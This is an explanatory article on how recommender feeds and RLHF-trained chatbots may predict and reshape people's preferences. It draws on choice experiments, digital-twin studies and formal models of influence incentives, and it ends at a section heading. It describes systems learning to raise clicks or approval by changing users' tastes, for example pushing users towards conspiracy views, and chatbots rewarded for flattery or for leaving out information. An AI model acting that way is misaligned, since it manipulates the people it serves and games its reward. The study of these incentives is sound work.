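# Risks from AI systems that predict and shape people's preferences too well

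## What it means to predict or shape a preference

Many AI systems work by predicting what people will choose. A video service ranks clips by how likely a viewer is to watch them, and AI companies train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers in law, psychology and computer science worry that such systems can also change or narrow what people want. This could happen even when the software works as its makers intended, with no false statements or hostile users involved.

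*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gives an ordinary case in which YouTube's recommendations turn a casual listener into a devoted fan over one weekend. Suppose a woman plays one song by a band on a Friday evening. The site offers a live version, then an interview, then a stranger's ranking of the albums. By Sunday night she has watched eleven hours of these videos, bought a concert ticket and lost interest in the jazz she used to play. Perhaps nothing went wrong, since the videos were what their titles promised and nobody at the company planned this. People also became fans before recommendation software existed, often because of a pushy friend, and most of them are glad of it. A firmer judgment depends on what she wanted, in which sense of "wanted", and what part the software played.

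### Three senses of preference

A preference is a person's ranking of options. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes how different fields identify preferences. Economists often infer them from choices and call them revealed preferences. Philosophers and some social scientists ask people directly, which gives stated preferences. Several fields appeal to idealised preferences, which a person would hold after calm reflection, with full information and enough time.

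These differ in the listener's case. At one in the morning she clicks on another video instead of going to bed. If a survey asked what she would like to see more of, she would say jazz and documentaries. When she thinks it over a week later, she is happy to have found the band but regrets the lost sleep.

None of these is clearly the real one. Her click is equally consistent with liking the video more than sleep and with liking sleep more but being bad at stopping. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result from 2018 in which Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer cannot work out both what an agent prefers and how rational it is from its behaviour without adding normative assumptions. Asking people can also mislead, since they may shade the truth and their answers depend on how the question is worded. Relying on what people would prefer after reflection requires someone to decide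 which conditions for reflection are good. Franklin and colleagues point out that people may not want calm and full information to govern their choices, and that some people feel their true wants come out in more emotional moments.

Meta-preferences are preferences about which preferences to have, or about what may change them. A smoker who wishes not to want cigarettes has one. So does a listener who doesn't mind becoming a fan but would mind if a company had arranged it. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

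### Beliefs, options and wants

People's behaviour can change without their preferences changing. A listener who switches from jazz to a band may have learned that the band made a good live album, which changes her beliefs, or the site may have stopped offering her jazz, which changes her options. Her preference has changed only if she would now pick the band over jazz when offered both and knowing only what she knew about them before.

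Kanwal and Tran build this separation into a model. At each moment there is a state of the world *x*, the person's preferences *θ* and the person's beliefs *b*. The system takes an action *a*, within an interface *m* that its designers have laid out. What comes next is a matter of probability:

(*x*, *θ*, *b*) at the next moment ~ P( · | *x*, *θ*, *b*, *a*, *m* now)

In this notation, one action can change all three. Separating *a* from *m* also lets an investigator ask whether a change in *θ* came from the trained algorithm or from a design decision such as autoplay. But nobody observes *θ* or *b*, so the system and its auditors have to infer both from what the person does and says.

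### What the systems learn from

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for each user. It typically logs what each person clicks, watches and abandons, then uses these logs to estimate how likely a user is to click each item it could show next, or how long she will watch it. It sorts the items by that estimate, shows the top few, logs the result and updates its estimates. These estimates rely heavily on other people's logs. Collaborative filtering, a common method, is based on the assumption that people who behaved alike in the past have similar tastes. For example, a system might show a listener an interview because others who played the same song went on to watch it.

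Clicks, watch time and return visits are usually called engagement, and companies take them as a sign of what users want. Franklin and colleagues report that platforms have largely moved away from users' explicit ratings because ratings predict behaviour less well. They also stress that commercial systems aim for behaviour that benefits the platform, such as a purchase or a longer visit.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), chatbots learn from people's choices between answers to the same question. Engineers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, and the further one answer scores above another, the more likely a person should be to pick it. Engineers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The reward model stands in for the raters, so training can use far more answers than people could read.

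A feed learns mostly from choices, and a chatbot learns partly from stated judgements. Neither signal includes what a person would endorse a month later unless the operator (the company or person who deploys the system and sets its objective) collects that information. Kanwal and Tran add that RLHF and related methods treat human preferences as a single objective whose authority stays the same over time. This assumption is convenient for engineers but questionable if the product can change those preferences.

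### From a forecast to a changed preference

People like search engines that guess right, so it may not be obvious why predicting preferences "too well" would be a problem. The concern makes more sense when four things a system may do are considered separately.

| Step | In the listener's case | What "too well" would mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting a choice | The software estimates a 70% chance that she will play the live version next | The operator foresees her choices better than she does, and she has no idea of it |
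| Acting on the prediction (anticipation) | The live version starts by itself | The guess replaces the choice, and she never learns whether she would have picked something else |
| Influencing the choice | Of two clips she likes equally, she plays the one on top | The layout settles what she does, whatever her reasons |
| Changing the preference behind it (preference shaping) | A month later she would pick the band over jazz on any site | The system's score goes up because she has changed to fit what it offers, through a process she could not direct or stop |

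Predicting a preference and shaping it can occur separately. A researcher who predicts a listener's next click but never acts on the prediction does not influence the listener. A radio station that plays one song all day may change its audience's tastes without modelling anyone's preferences. A personalised system can do both, since a good forecast of how each user will react also helps it select what will influence that user.

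In practice, the hardest distinction to draw is between influencing a choice and changing a preference. A rough test is to remove the system and offer the person the same options and information she had before using it. If a listener who stopped playing jazz while using a music feed then goes back to it, the feed had influenced her choices without changing her tastes.

### How far people make up preferences as they choose

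Decades of experiments suggest that for many choices, people have no ranking of the options until someone asks for one. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) compares this to a baseball umpire who says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them." A recommender may therefore help form some preferences as well as discover existing ones.

Slovic's main evidence is a pair of bets that he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one chance of losing 24. The other gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 of losing 5. Each is worth nine chips on average, and people chose the two about equally often. The experimenters then asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% reversed their preference by putting a higher price on the riskier one.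 Slovic favours the explanation that people focus on the possible winnings when naming a price and on the odds when choosing. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding and checked thirteen possible objections, but still found the reversals. Other economists eventually eliminated them in experimental markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency.

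The wording of a choice can also change which option people prefer. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) retells the best-known framing experiment, in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people and offered a choice between a certain result and a gamble. About 70% took the certain option when it was described as 200 people saved, but only about 20% did when it was described as 400 people dying. A later replication by 36 teams found an effect roughly 53% to 67% as large. Gaines put a Covid version to 1,000 Americans in 2020 and found a gap of about five percentage points, small enough to be chance, although most other replications from that year found a clear effect. In a review of the wider research, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) call framing powerful but "not inevitable", since people can always reframe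 an issue for themselves.

Framing affects one answer at one moment. For preference shaping, it matters more whether making a choice changes what a person likes afterwards. In the standard experiment, people rate a set of items, choose between pairs of them, and then rate them again. Ratings of the chosen items tend to rise, and ratings of the rejected ones tend to fall. In 2010 Chen and Risen found a flaw in this method. Ratings are noisy, and a choice is further evidence of what the person already liked, so the second ratings could move towards the choice even if the person's preferences hadn't changed. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 studies with 2,191 participants that had corrected for this flaw, and still found a shift of 0.40 standard deviations.

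Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2023), in *Does choice change preferences?*, found no evidence that choosing a lottery made people prefer it. They first paired each lottery with one that was plainly better or plainly worse, so that taking or refusing it revealed nothing about taste. They then offered it against a new lottery, with real money at stake. Participants who had earlier taken the lotteries chose them 6.05 times out of eight on average, and those who had earlier refused them did so 6.02 times. This result and that of the pooled studies can both be right, because the pooled studies made people weigh one attraction against another, and Alós-Ferrer and Granic deliberately removed that weighing. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, report that the shift is largest when the choice is hard. They suggest that people bring in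 another consideration to settle a hard choice and keep applying it afterwards. For example, someone who rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally high for taste might think about health, take the orange, and then continue to count health when rating both.

It is less clear how long these changes in preference last. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008), 28 students chose between two imaginary jobs. Their ratings of features such as a short commute or a private office shifted to favour the job they picked, but were back at the starting level a week later. In a second experiment with 82 students, the shift faded within 15 minutes. *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (Tali Sharot and colleagues, 2012) found changes that were still present two and a half to three years later among 39 students who had rated 80 holiday destinations.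 Both studies used small samples and hypothetical choices. Their results may differ because Simon's group measured how much people valued general features, while Sharot's group measured how much they liked the chosen option itself. It may be easier to make someone fond of one band than to change what they value in music, and the fondness may last longer.

People are also unreliable at reporting their own preferences. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly swapped jams after a taste test, and participants gave reasons for a choice they had not made. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) secretly altered Swedish voters' answers to a political survey. Participants noticed at most 22% of the altered answers, and their voting intentions shifted.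 But Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran a similar experiment in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. Their participants were also less confident about altered answers they had failed to notice, which suggests that they had some preference beforehand.

The experiments suggest that people's preferences are firm when they know the options, choose repeatedly and bear the consequences of their mistakes, and malleable when the options are new and nearly alike. A video feed mostly offers new and similar options, which gives a system room to shape what people want. This also weakens the simplest complaint, that the system overrides people's preferences, because often there was no settled preference to override, as with the listener who had no opinion about the band on Friday afternoon.

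### Where the worry comes from

The legal scholar Karen Yeung gave the concern an early name in *'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2017). In behavioural economics, a nudge arranges options to change behaviour predictably without forbidding any of them or significantly changing what they cost. Yeung contrasts a speed hump, which is the same for everyone, including ambulances, with Google Maps. When a driver ignores the suggested route, Google Maps immediately computes a new one from live data on that car and all the others. Such systems also send data back to the company for other uses, and one change to an algorithm at Facebook can reach millions of people at once. Yeung wrote more about steering decisions than about changing the tastes behind them.

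Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) argues that firms that sell predictions of behaviour gain by intervening to make the predictions come true. *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argues that an algorithm rewarded for clicks can earn more reward by making its users more predictable. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Russell's book also proposes that machines' only goal should be to learn and satisfy human preferences. Franklin and colleagues reply that any such plan is futile unless it accounts for AI's power to change those preferences.

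Not everyone accepted that this was already happening. A 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepted Russell's point in principle but argued that the algorithms of the day were unlikely to gain much by changing people's preferences, since finding what they would already click on was much easier. It also argued that introducing someone to a new channel is different from changing what they want.

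Franklin (2022) said in a talk that the changes in users are often unintended, that they suit the owners by making users more predictable, and that the algorithms are doing what they were designed to do. In a paper from the same year, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues call for a joint research field, "Preference Science", that draws on psychology, computer science, law and philosophy. They ask for experiments that measure preference as the main outcome while varying people's surroundings, abilities and behaviour.

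## What accurate prediction does to choice, even without influence

A system that predicts people's choices well could harm those people even if it never changed what they want. How much this matters depends on how accurate the predictions are. AI now predicts fairly well how people in general will act in familiar situations, and what a particular person thinks about subjects close to ones they have already discussed. It is much worse at predicting how one person will differ from others on a new question.

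### How well AI predicts individual choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 on the records of 160 psychology experiments. In these experiments, 60,092 people made 10.7 million choices, for example between gambles or between slot machines with unknown payouts. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a participant's next choice from their session so far. The team kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data and measured how much probability Centaur gave to their actual choices. Its average error, the negative logarithm of that probability, was 0.44, which corresponds to a probability of about 64%. Psychologists' own models, each built for one kind of task, had an error of 0.56 (about 57%), and Llama without the extra training had an error of 0.58 (about 56%). Centaur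 beat the specialist models in all but one experiment, but the margin was modest and it still missed much of what people did.

Some of what Centaur missed may be noise that no model could predict. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same records and found that one less than a hundredth of Centaur's size could match it on new participants. Larger models improved so little that the scores fell in a narrow band, "as though against a ceiling". On eighteen experiments outside the training data, the scores varied more and larger models did clearly better. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that on a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training, a purpose-built model predicted people better, and that Centaur, when it took the test itself, stuck to outdated rules far more than people do. *Not Even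 Wrong* (2025) objects that this line of work leads to a model of behaviour without cognition. That is a serious objection to a theory of the mind, but it matters little to a company that only wants to know what a customer will do next.

Centaur has data on each participant from only a single session. A digital twin is a language model given a long record of one real person and asked to answer as that person would. Interest in twins grew after *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) described twins built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The first version reported that the twins matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. The current version uses a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives it survey answers as well as the interviews. These twins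 pick the person's actual answer to questions on politics, religion, family and similar subjects 72.8% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer is right 59.3% of the time, and the people themselves repeated their answers 79.5% of the time, so the twins close about two-thirds of the gap between guessing and people's own consistency. But in games played for real money, the twins predicted people's choices no better than guessing that everyone would make the average choice.

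*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports weaker results on a wider range of questions. The researchers invited 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies, and compared 164 outcomes with the twins' answers. On a scale where a one-point miss on a seven-point question scores 0.833, the twins averaged 0.748. Twins given only demographic facts scored 0.746, a model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between twins and people averaged 0.20, where 0 would mean that the twins' answers didn't help predict who would answer higher than whom.

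A twin can score well in such tests while capturing little about any individual. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) points out that most answers lie fairly near the average for the question, so predicting the average for everybody does well. In all four of the paper's datasets, it did better than the language model. In a dataset where the same people answered the same questions twice, about 61% of the variation around the average was stable. Most of this stable variation was specific to a person and a question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. The language model recovered about a tenth of these specific differences, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

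*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap between predicting groups and predicting individuals in twelve classic experiments. In the framing experiment, for example, the twins showed an average effect of 0.94 standard deviations, close to the 0.76 found in people. But within each version of the question, the correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers was 0.003, so the twins did not help predict which individuals would differ from the average. The median correlation across the twelve experiments was 0.028. The best model reached 0.22 on a question about prejudice between political parties, where knowing a person's party ought to help. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a dataset of 208,021 participants, adding facts such as age, education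 and clinical diagnoses barely changed the predictions. It also found that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant makes it slightly worse at predicting people.

The most encouraging figures for twins come from Germany. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from an existing household survey and tested them on 183 held-out questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation was 0.59. Each person had been asked more than 900 survey questions in 2023, on topics such as work, family and spending, so these twins probably had evidence closer to the test questions than those of Peng and colleagues. *NextMe-800* (2026) tests how well models predict a person's next activity from months of first-person video, a task closer to daily life. Leading models scored 0.35 to 0.38, about 0.15 more than a rule that repeats the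 last event.

Twin studies may understate how well a large platform can predict people's choices. Ahn and colleagues also fitted an ordinary regression to the same personal records, but let it learn from other people's answers to the same question. In one dataset, the regression explained 15.4% of the variation around the average, compared with 5.3% for the language model. Recommender systems have large amounts of this kind of data, make similar predictions many times a day and get quick feedback. They could therefore plausibly predict people's choices of songs, videos and routine purchases well. There is much less evidence that they can do this for choices people make once, such as whether to move abroad.

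### The argument from lost occasions to choose

Suppose, then, that a system does anticipate someone well within some part of life. The argument that this could harm them runs as follows.

1. People form and revise their preferences partly by choosing.
2. A system that predicts a person's choices well, and acts on the predictions, leaves that person fewer occasions to choose.
3. A person with fewer occasions to choose will form fewer preferences and revise them less, unless something else makes up for it.
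4. All of this can happen while the person gets what they want at every moment.

A system can therefore weaken the process by which people form preferences while satisfying every preference they currently have, so a satisfaction survey would not detect the problem.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that choosing develops a person. He compared the faculties people use to make choices to muscles, which improve "only by being used". The experiments on choice and preference give this some support, although the shifts they found were moderate and did not always last. People also acquire tastes without choosing anything, as children do with the food their parents serve, so taking away opportunities to choose would probably slow the development of preferences but not stop it.

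Accurate prediction may not take away the choices that shape people's preferences. Those tend to be close choices, which are hard to predict. A choice is easiest to predict when the person already has a firm preference, and then the person learns little from making it again. Someone who has drunk black coffee every morning for twenty years loses nothing important when a machine has it ready. A system that acted only when it was nearly certain would therefore take over routine choices and leave the formative ones to the person.

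This is a good reply, but it assumes more caution than many products are designed to have. Autoplay starts the video the viewer is most likely to choose next, whether the estimated chance is 95% or 35%. People also need to test even their firm preferences occasionally. The coffee drinker may find out that he now prefers tea only on a morning when he has to decide.

*An immediate danger from AI*, a professor's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a real case in which people get what they want and may be worse off. Students who have AI do their coursework get a finished assignment but skip the thinking it was for. The professor cannot tell whether they are giving in to temptation or just don't care much about learning. A third possibility, based on the argument from lost occasions, is that some would have come to care by doing the work.

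### A butler who never needs to ask

The argument is easier to test with an imaginary butler who has worked for one man for years, understands him perfectly and never has to ask what he wants. He always chooses the tea, bedside book and dinner guests his employer would have picked. The butler never lies, wants nothing for himself and doesn't try to change the man's tastes.

However, "what he would have picked" can mean what the man would pick if someone asked him now, or what he would pick now if he had been choosing for himself all along. These are the same in the first month but may differ ten years later. Left to himself, the man might have gone into a bookshop that was out of detective novels, bought a history of Venice instead, and spent every summer in the city since. In fact he still likes detective novels, so the butler is right to bring him one. Nobody can check what he would have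 wanted after ten years of choosing for himself, because that never happened.

A cleverer butler might work out that his employer would have become interested in Venice by now if he had been choosing his own books, and leave a history of the city by the bed. But the employer has not developed that interest and will ask for his detective novel. The butler would have to override what his employer wants now to serve an interest he never developed. He could put out both books, but he would then be offering a choice instead of anticipating what his employer wants.

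The employer is not necessarily worse off. He may enjoy detective novels all his life, and choosing for himself might have led him to gambling instead of Venice. But he has lost a way of finding out whether he is worse off, and he never decided to give it up. How bad that is depends on the subject. Most people would accept this loss when choosing tea, but fewer would accept it when choosing their friends or their politics.

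### How acting on a prediction can make it true

The example assumes that the butler is right. The operator of a real system has to measure accuracy, and acting on a prediction can distort the measurement. *Performative Prediction* (Juan Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) calls a model performatively stable if it is the best predictor of the data that its own use produces. Such a model can look very accurate partly because people's behaviour has adjusted to it.

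Suppose the listener who discovered a band through a video site wants to hear the band on 60 evenings out of 100 and jazz on the other 40, and the software predicts the band every time. If the band's music starts automatically, she bothers to switch on only 10 of the 40 evenings when she would have preferred jazz.

| Arrangement | Evenings with the band | Evenings with jazz | Measured accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
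| She chooses from an open screen | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| The band starts by itself and jazz is in a menu | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| The band starts by itself and the site has dropped jazz | 100 | 0 | 100% |

Her tastes are the same in every row, and the software knows no more about them in the last row than in the first. If she wants the predicted item on a share *q* of occasions, and switches with probability *s* on the others, then

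measured accuracy = *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*)

With *q* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.25, accuracy is 90%. As *s* falls towards zero, accuracy rises towards 100% whatever *q* is. If she could not switch, software that guessed her wishes correctly on only one evening in ten would still be 100% accurate.

An operator could cause this result without any bad intention. After a few months the logs show jazz on only one evening in ten, so a product team drops it to make room for something more popular. The team can't tell from the logs whether this is the first listener or a different one who wanted the band on 90 evenings out of 100 and always switched on the other ten. To tell the two apart, the team could show an open screen with nothing playing on a random tenth of evenings. If the first listener picks the band on about six in ten of those, then inertia explains about a third of her evenings with the band.

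Studies of digital twins largely avoid this problem, because researchers collect people's answers separately and do not act on the twin's predictions. Accuracy figures from a live product deserve more suspicion. They also matter for the argument from lost occasions, because an operator would cite rising accuracy as a reason to ask users less often.

### Delegation, saved effort and predictability

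People often hand over choices without losing control of their lives. A diner may ask a friend who knows the restaurant to order for both of them. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin argued that a person who wants the discipline of a monastery or an army is not less autonomous for that reason alone. This seems right, and it means autonomy cannot require people to choose everything themselves.

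A diner who lets someone else choose a meal has decided to delegate that one choice and will find out how the food tastes, but software often starts predicting what people want without being asked. In work on robots, *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes customisation, where users set the robot's behaviour themselves, from personalisation, where the robot's software infers what they would like. Only customisation clearly resembles the diner's request. People who delegate also need to stay aware of the alternatives. A man whose butler chooses his dinners can judge them only while he still has some idea of what else he might like to eat.

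Anticipation also saves effort, which people can spend on choices they care about more. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a model that learned each user's preferences would spare people from repeating the same instructions. Andriella and colleagues add that manual settings disadvantage people who lack time, technical skill or confidence. A mother whose groceries are ordered for her might use the saved hour to compare schools, or she might spend it on a feed that picks each video for her and gain no choices. Neither paper measures how people use the time they save, so this objection rests on the hope that they spend it on choices they care about. The objection is strongest when people can say which choices they want to keep making themselves.

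Another objection is that a person can be predictable and still free. Suppose a husband is certain that his wife will order the fish, writes this down and keeps the note in his pocket. She still reads the menu and could still order the lamb. The example refutes the view that prediction by itself takes away freedom. It does not refute the argument from lost occasions, which would apply only if he ordered the fish before she arrived.

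### Patients who can no longer choose

Medical ethics has a harder case, in which the person can no longer choose. When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, doctors often ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled studies in which people said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and relatives tried to guess their answers. The relatives were right only 68% of the time.

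In 2014 Rid and Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate a patient's wishes from surveys of similar people. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of a group. Sharadin (2018) compared it to deciding a legal case on statistics alone. To answer such objections, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp and colleagues, 2024) proposed adapting a language model to the individual with personal material such as earlier treatment decisions. It argued that the model's predictions would better reflect the patient's own reasons and values. Sharadin replied that such a predictor was neither technically feasible nor ethically desirable.

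The tests of digital twins partly support the doubts about feasibility. Rich personal records improve predictions of people's attitudes, but language models still miss most of what is specific to one person and one question. Few people have had to decide whether to stay on a ventilator, so a patient's records may contain no similar decision. Doctors would also struggle to learn from mistakes. If they withdraw treatment because a model predicts the patient would want that, the patient dies and nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. Researchers can check such a model only by asking people who are well enough to answer, and those people have to imagine the situation.

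If the predictor were right 90% of the time, the case for using it would be strong, because relatives get about a third of these decisions wrong. The argument from lost occasions would give no reason to reject it, since the patient has no choice left to make. But greater accuracy does not answer Jakob Mainz's (2023) objection to the original proposal, which is that a patient may have had a meta-preference against letting an algorithm decide. She might prefer her sister's guess even if it is more likely to be wrong. Doctors could use the model to predict that meta-preference too, but they would then be relying on the disputed method to justify its own use. It would be better to ask people about this while they are well.

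Accurate prediction could lead people to skip choices while they are still able to make them. Someone who expects a model to predict her treatment wishes may never write an advance directive or have the awkward conversation with her family about dying, and she may have no settled view until she does one or the other. A clinic could use the same model to find the treatment decisions where its predictions about her are least certain, and ask her about those while she can still answer.

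## How optimising for clicks or approval comes to change what people want

The imaginary butler predicted his employer's choices perfectly and had nothing to gain from changing them. Engineers train many real systems, however, to raise a score that depends on how users respond. Russell argued in *Human Compatible* that such a system can raise its score either by getting better at giving people what they want or by changing people so that they are easier to satisfy.

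Take the listener who became a fan of a band over one weekend. Suppose fans of the band click nine in ten of the clips they see, while jazz lovers have more varied tastes and click four in ten. A feed that earns a point per click might learn to predict a jazz lover's tastes better and raise her rate to five in ten. Or it could show her clips that turn her into a fan of the band, and raise her rate to nine in ten. Russell's own example is political. He suggested that people with extreme views are easier to predict, so a feed trained on clicks would tend to move its users towards the extremes.

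A recommender system can learn to change people's tastes without anyone intending it. Training tries out many ways of selecting clips and keeps those that bring more clicks, whether they work by predicting people's tastes better or by changing them. The software needs no concept of a taste, and its engineers may never learn why the clicks went up.

In practice, whether optimising for clicks changes what people want depends on how much a feed can change their tastes and on whether training counts clicks that come much later. A formal model helps make these conditions exact.

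### A model in which the person can change

Engineers often describe a problem of this kind as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the world is in some state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s*′ with probabilities that depend on *s* and *a*. A reward function *R* scores each step. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward over *H* steps. *H* is the horizon, or how far ahead results count when the system chooses an action.

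An ordinary MDP has one reward function that never changes. This suits chess, where a win is always a win, but not a person who may come to like what she used to dislike. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, therefore proposed the dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP. Russell is one of the paper's authors. A DR-MDP has five parts:

- a set of states *s* of the world
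- a set of actions *a* open to the system
- a set of cognitive states *θ* that the person can be in
- a reward function R(s, a, s′; θ) for each cognitive state, which gives the score the person would give while in it
- transition probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so that an action can change the person as well as the world

The cognitive state covers everything that affects the person's evaluations, including beliefs and moods, so it is broader than the *θ* in Kanwal and Tran's model, which stands for preferences alone. Carroll and colleagues define it broadly because existing methods infer what people want from their clicks and ratings, and can't reliably tell a new taste from a new belief or a passing mood. Results about DR-MDPs therefore concern influence on people's evaluations, which is preference shaping only when their preferences change.

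One can treat *θ* as part of the state and go back to an ordinary MDP. But someone would still have to decide which version of the person scores each action, and that decision is most of the difficulty.

To say that a system influenced someone, it is also necessary to say what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system has a do-nothing policy, π_noop. People's tastes drift for many reasons, so even under this policy the person's cognitive states could take various courses, each with some probability. A policy π influences the person if it changes those probabilities:

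P(course of θ | π) ≠ P(course of θ | π_noop)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it changes what people want. This definition doesn't require a motive, so it also covers side effects. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system trained only to act as randomly as possible. It would gain nothing from changing what people want, but if random behaviour happened to do so, its objective would still count as creating an influence incentive.

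The weakest part of the definition is the do-nothing policy. For a video feed, doing nothing could mean having no feed, showing the newest videos first, or showing those with the most votes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the choice can be somewhat arbitrary, and a feed might count as influencing its users under one do-nothing policy but not another.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the paper's main example, a man named Bob can be in one of two cognitive states: his natural state or that of a conspiracy theorist. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy videos or does nothing. The videos make or keep him a conspiracy theorist, and if the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Bob scores the two actions as follows.

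| | System does nothing | System shows the videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him the videos, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while converted Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP like this normatively ambiguous, because no single policy is optimal under every reward function that the person could come to have. More data about Bob would not remove the ambiguity, since the model already specifies exactly what both versions of him want.

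Most people will side with natural Bob, but the same numbers also describe a different case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Here many people would side with the energised Diana, or at least hesitate. The two problems are mathematically identical, so a formula that uses only the scores and transitions can't favour both natural Bob and energised Diana. If the cases really differ, they differ in something the scores and transitions don't capture, such as how the change came about.

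### What feeds and chatbots are trained to maximise

When a person wants different things at different times, a system's objective has to give weight to one set of preferences or the other. Engineers may make this choice unknowingly when they decide when to collect feedback.

A feed gets its feedback at every step, from the user as she is at that moment. Some platforms use reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to earn the highest total reward over many steps, with clicks or watch time as the reward. This resembles what Carroll and colleagues call the real-time objective:

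U_RT = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), summed over steps t = 0 to H − 1

Each step is scored by the preferences the person has at the time. Natural Bob gives the first showing of the videos −100, and Converted Bob gives each later showing 100. Over H steps, a system that always shows the videos scores 100H − 200, while one that does nothing scores 10H. Showing the videos therefore scores lower over one or two steps and higher over three or more.

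Chatbots trained by RLHF get their feedback later. A rater who compares two answers usually reads each one to the end, and if an answer changes her mind along the way, she judges it with her mind already changed. This resembles the final-reward objective:

U_final = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_H), summed over the same steps

Each step here is a token, a short piece of text that a chatbot produces, and the user's cognitive state at the end determines the score for every step. In Bob's case, this removes the initial penalty for showing him the videos, because once converted he approves of that first showing in retrospect. Converting him therefore raises the score even over a single step.

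| Steps | Do nothing (both objectives) | Always show the videos (real-time) | Always show the videos (final-reward) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

People sometimes judge an experience better afterwards. A student may hate a hard course while taking it and be glad of it later, and most people would trust the later opinion. But an AI system that shapes preferences has had the most time to influence that later opinion.

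RLHF matches the final-reward objective only loosely, as Carroll and colleagues admit. The match assumes that a rater's evaluation shifts slightly with each token, and that she returns to the same frame of mind before she reads the next answer. If a step is a whole reply instead of a token, ordinary RLHF looks more like the myopic objective, which counts only the reward for the next step. If users rated every reply in a long conversation, training the chatbot on the total would resemble the real-time objective, while training it on a single rating at the end would resemble the final-reward objective.

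What a chatbot learns also depends on who rates it. If paid raters judge its conversations with other people, training rewards the chatbot for winning over the raters. This affects users to the extent that the same things win them over. Carroll and colleagues suggest this as one way to understand why chatbots flatter, sound authoritative or leave out information.

The real-time objective can also favour a change that no version of the person wants. In another of the paper's examples, a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, he scores each option 20 points higher, at 25 and 20. Both versions of him would rather be left alone. But over three steps, leaving him alone scores 15 in total, while influencing him twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

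This man may really be 20 points better off, as a defender of the objective could say, or he may just rate videos more generously than before. Adding up the scores assumes that a point means the same before and after the change, and neither clicks nor ratings can establish that. A defender could also say that natural Bob should have given the first videos lower scores if he minded so much. At −1,000, converting him would no longer produce a higher total over ten steps. But converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and there is no obvious point at which the two should stop.

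### When changing someone is bound to pay

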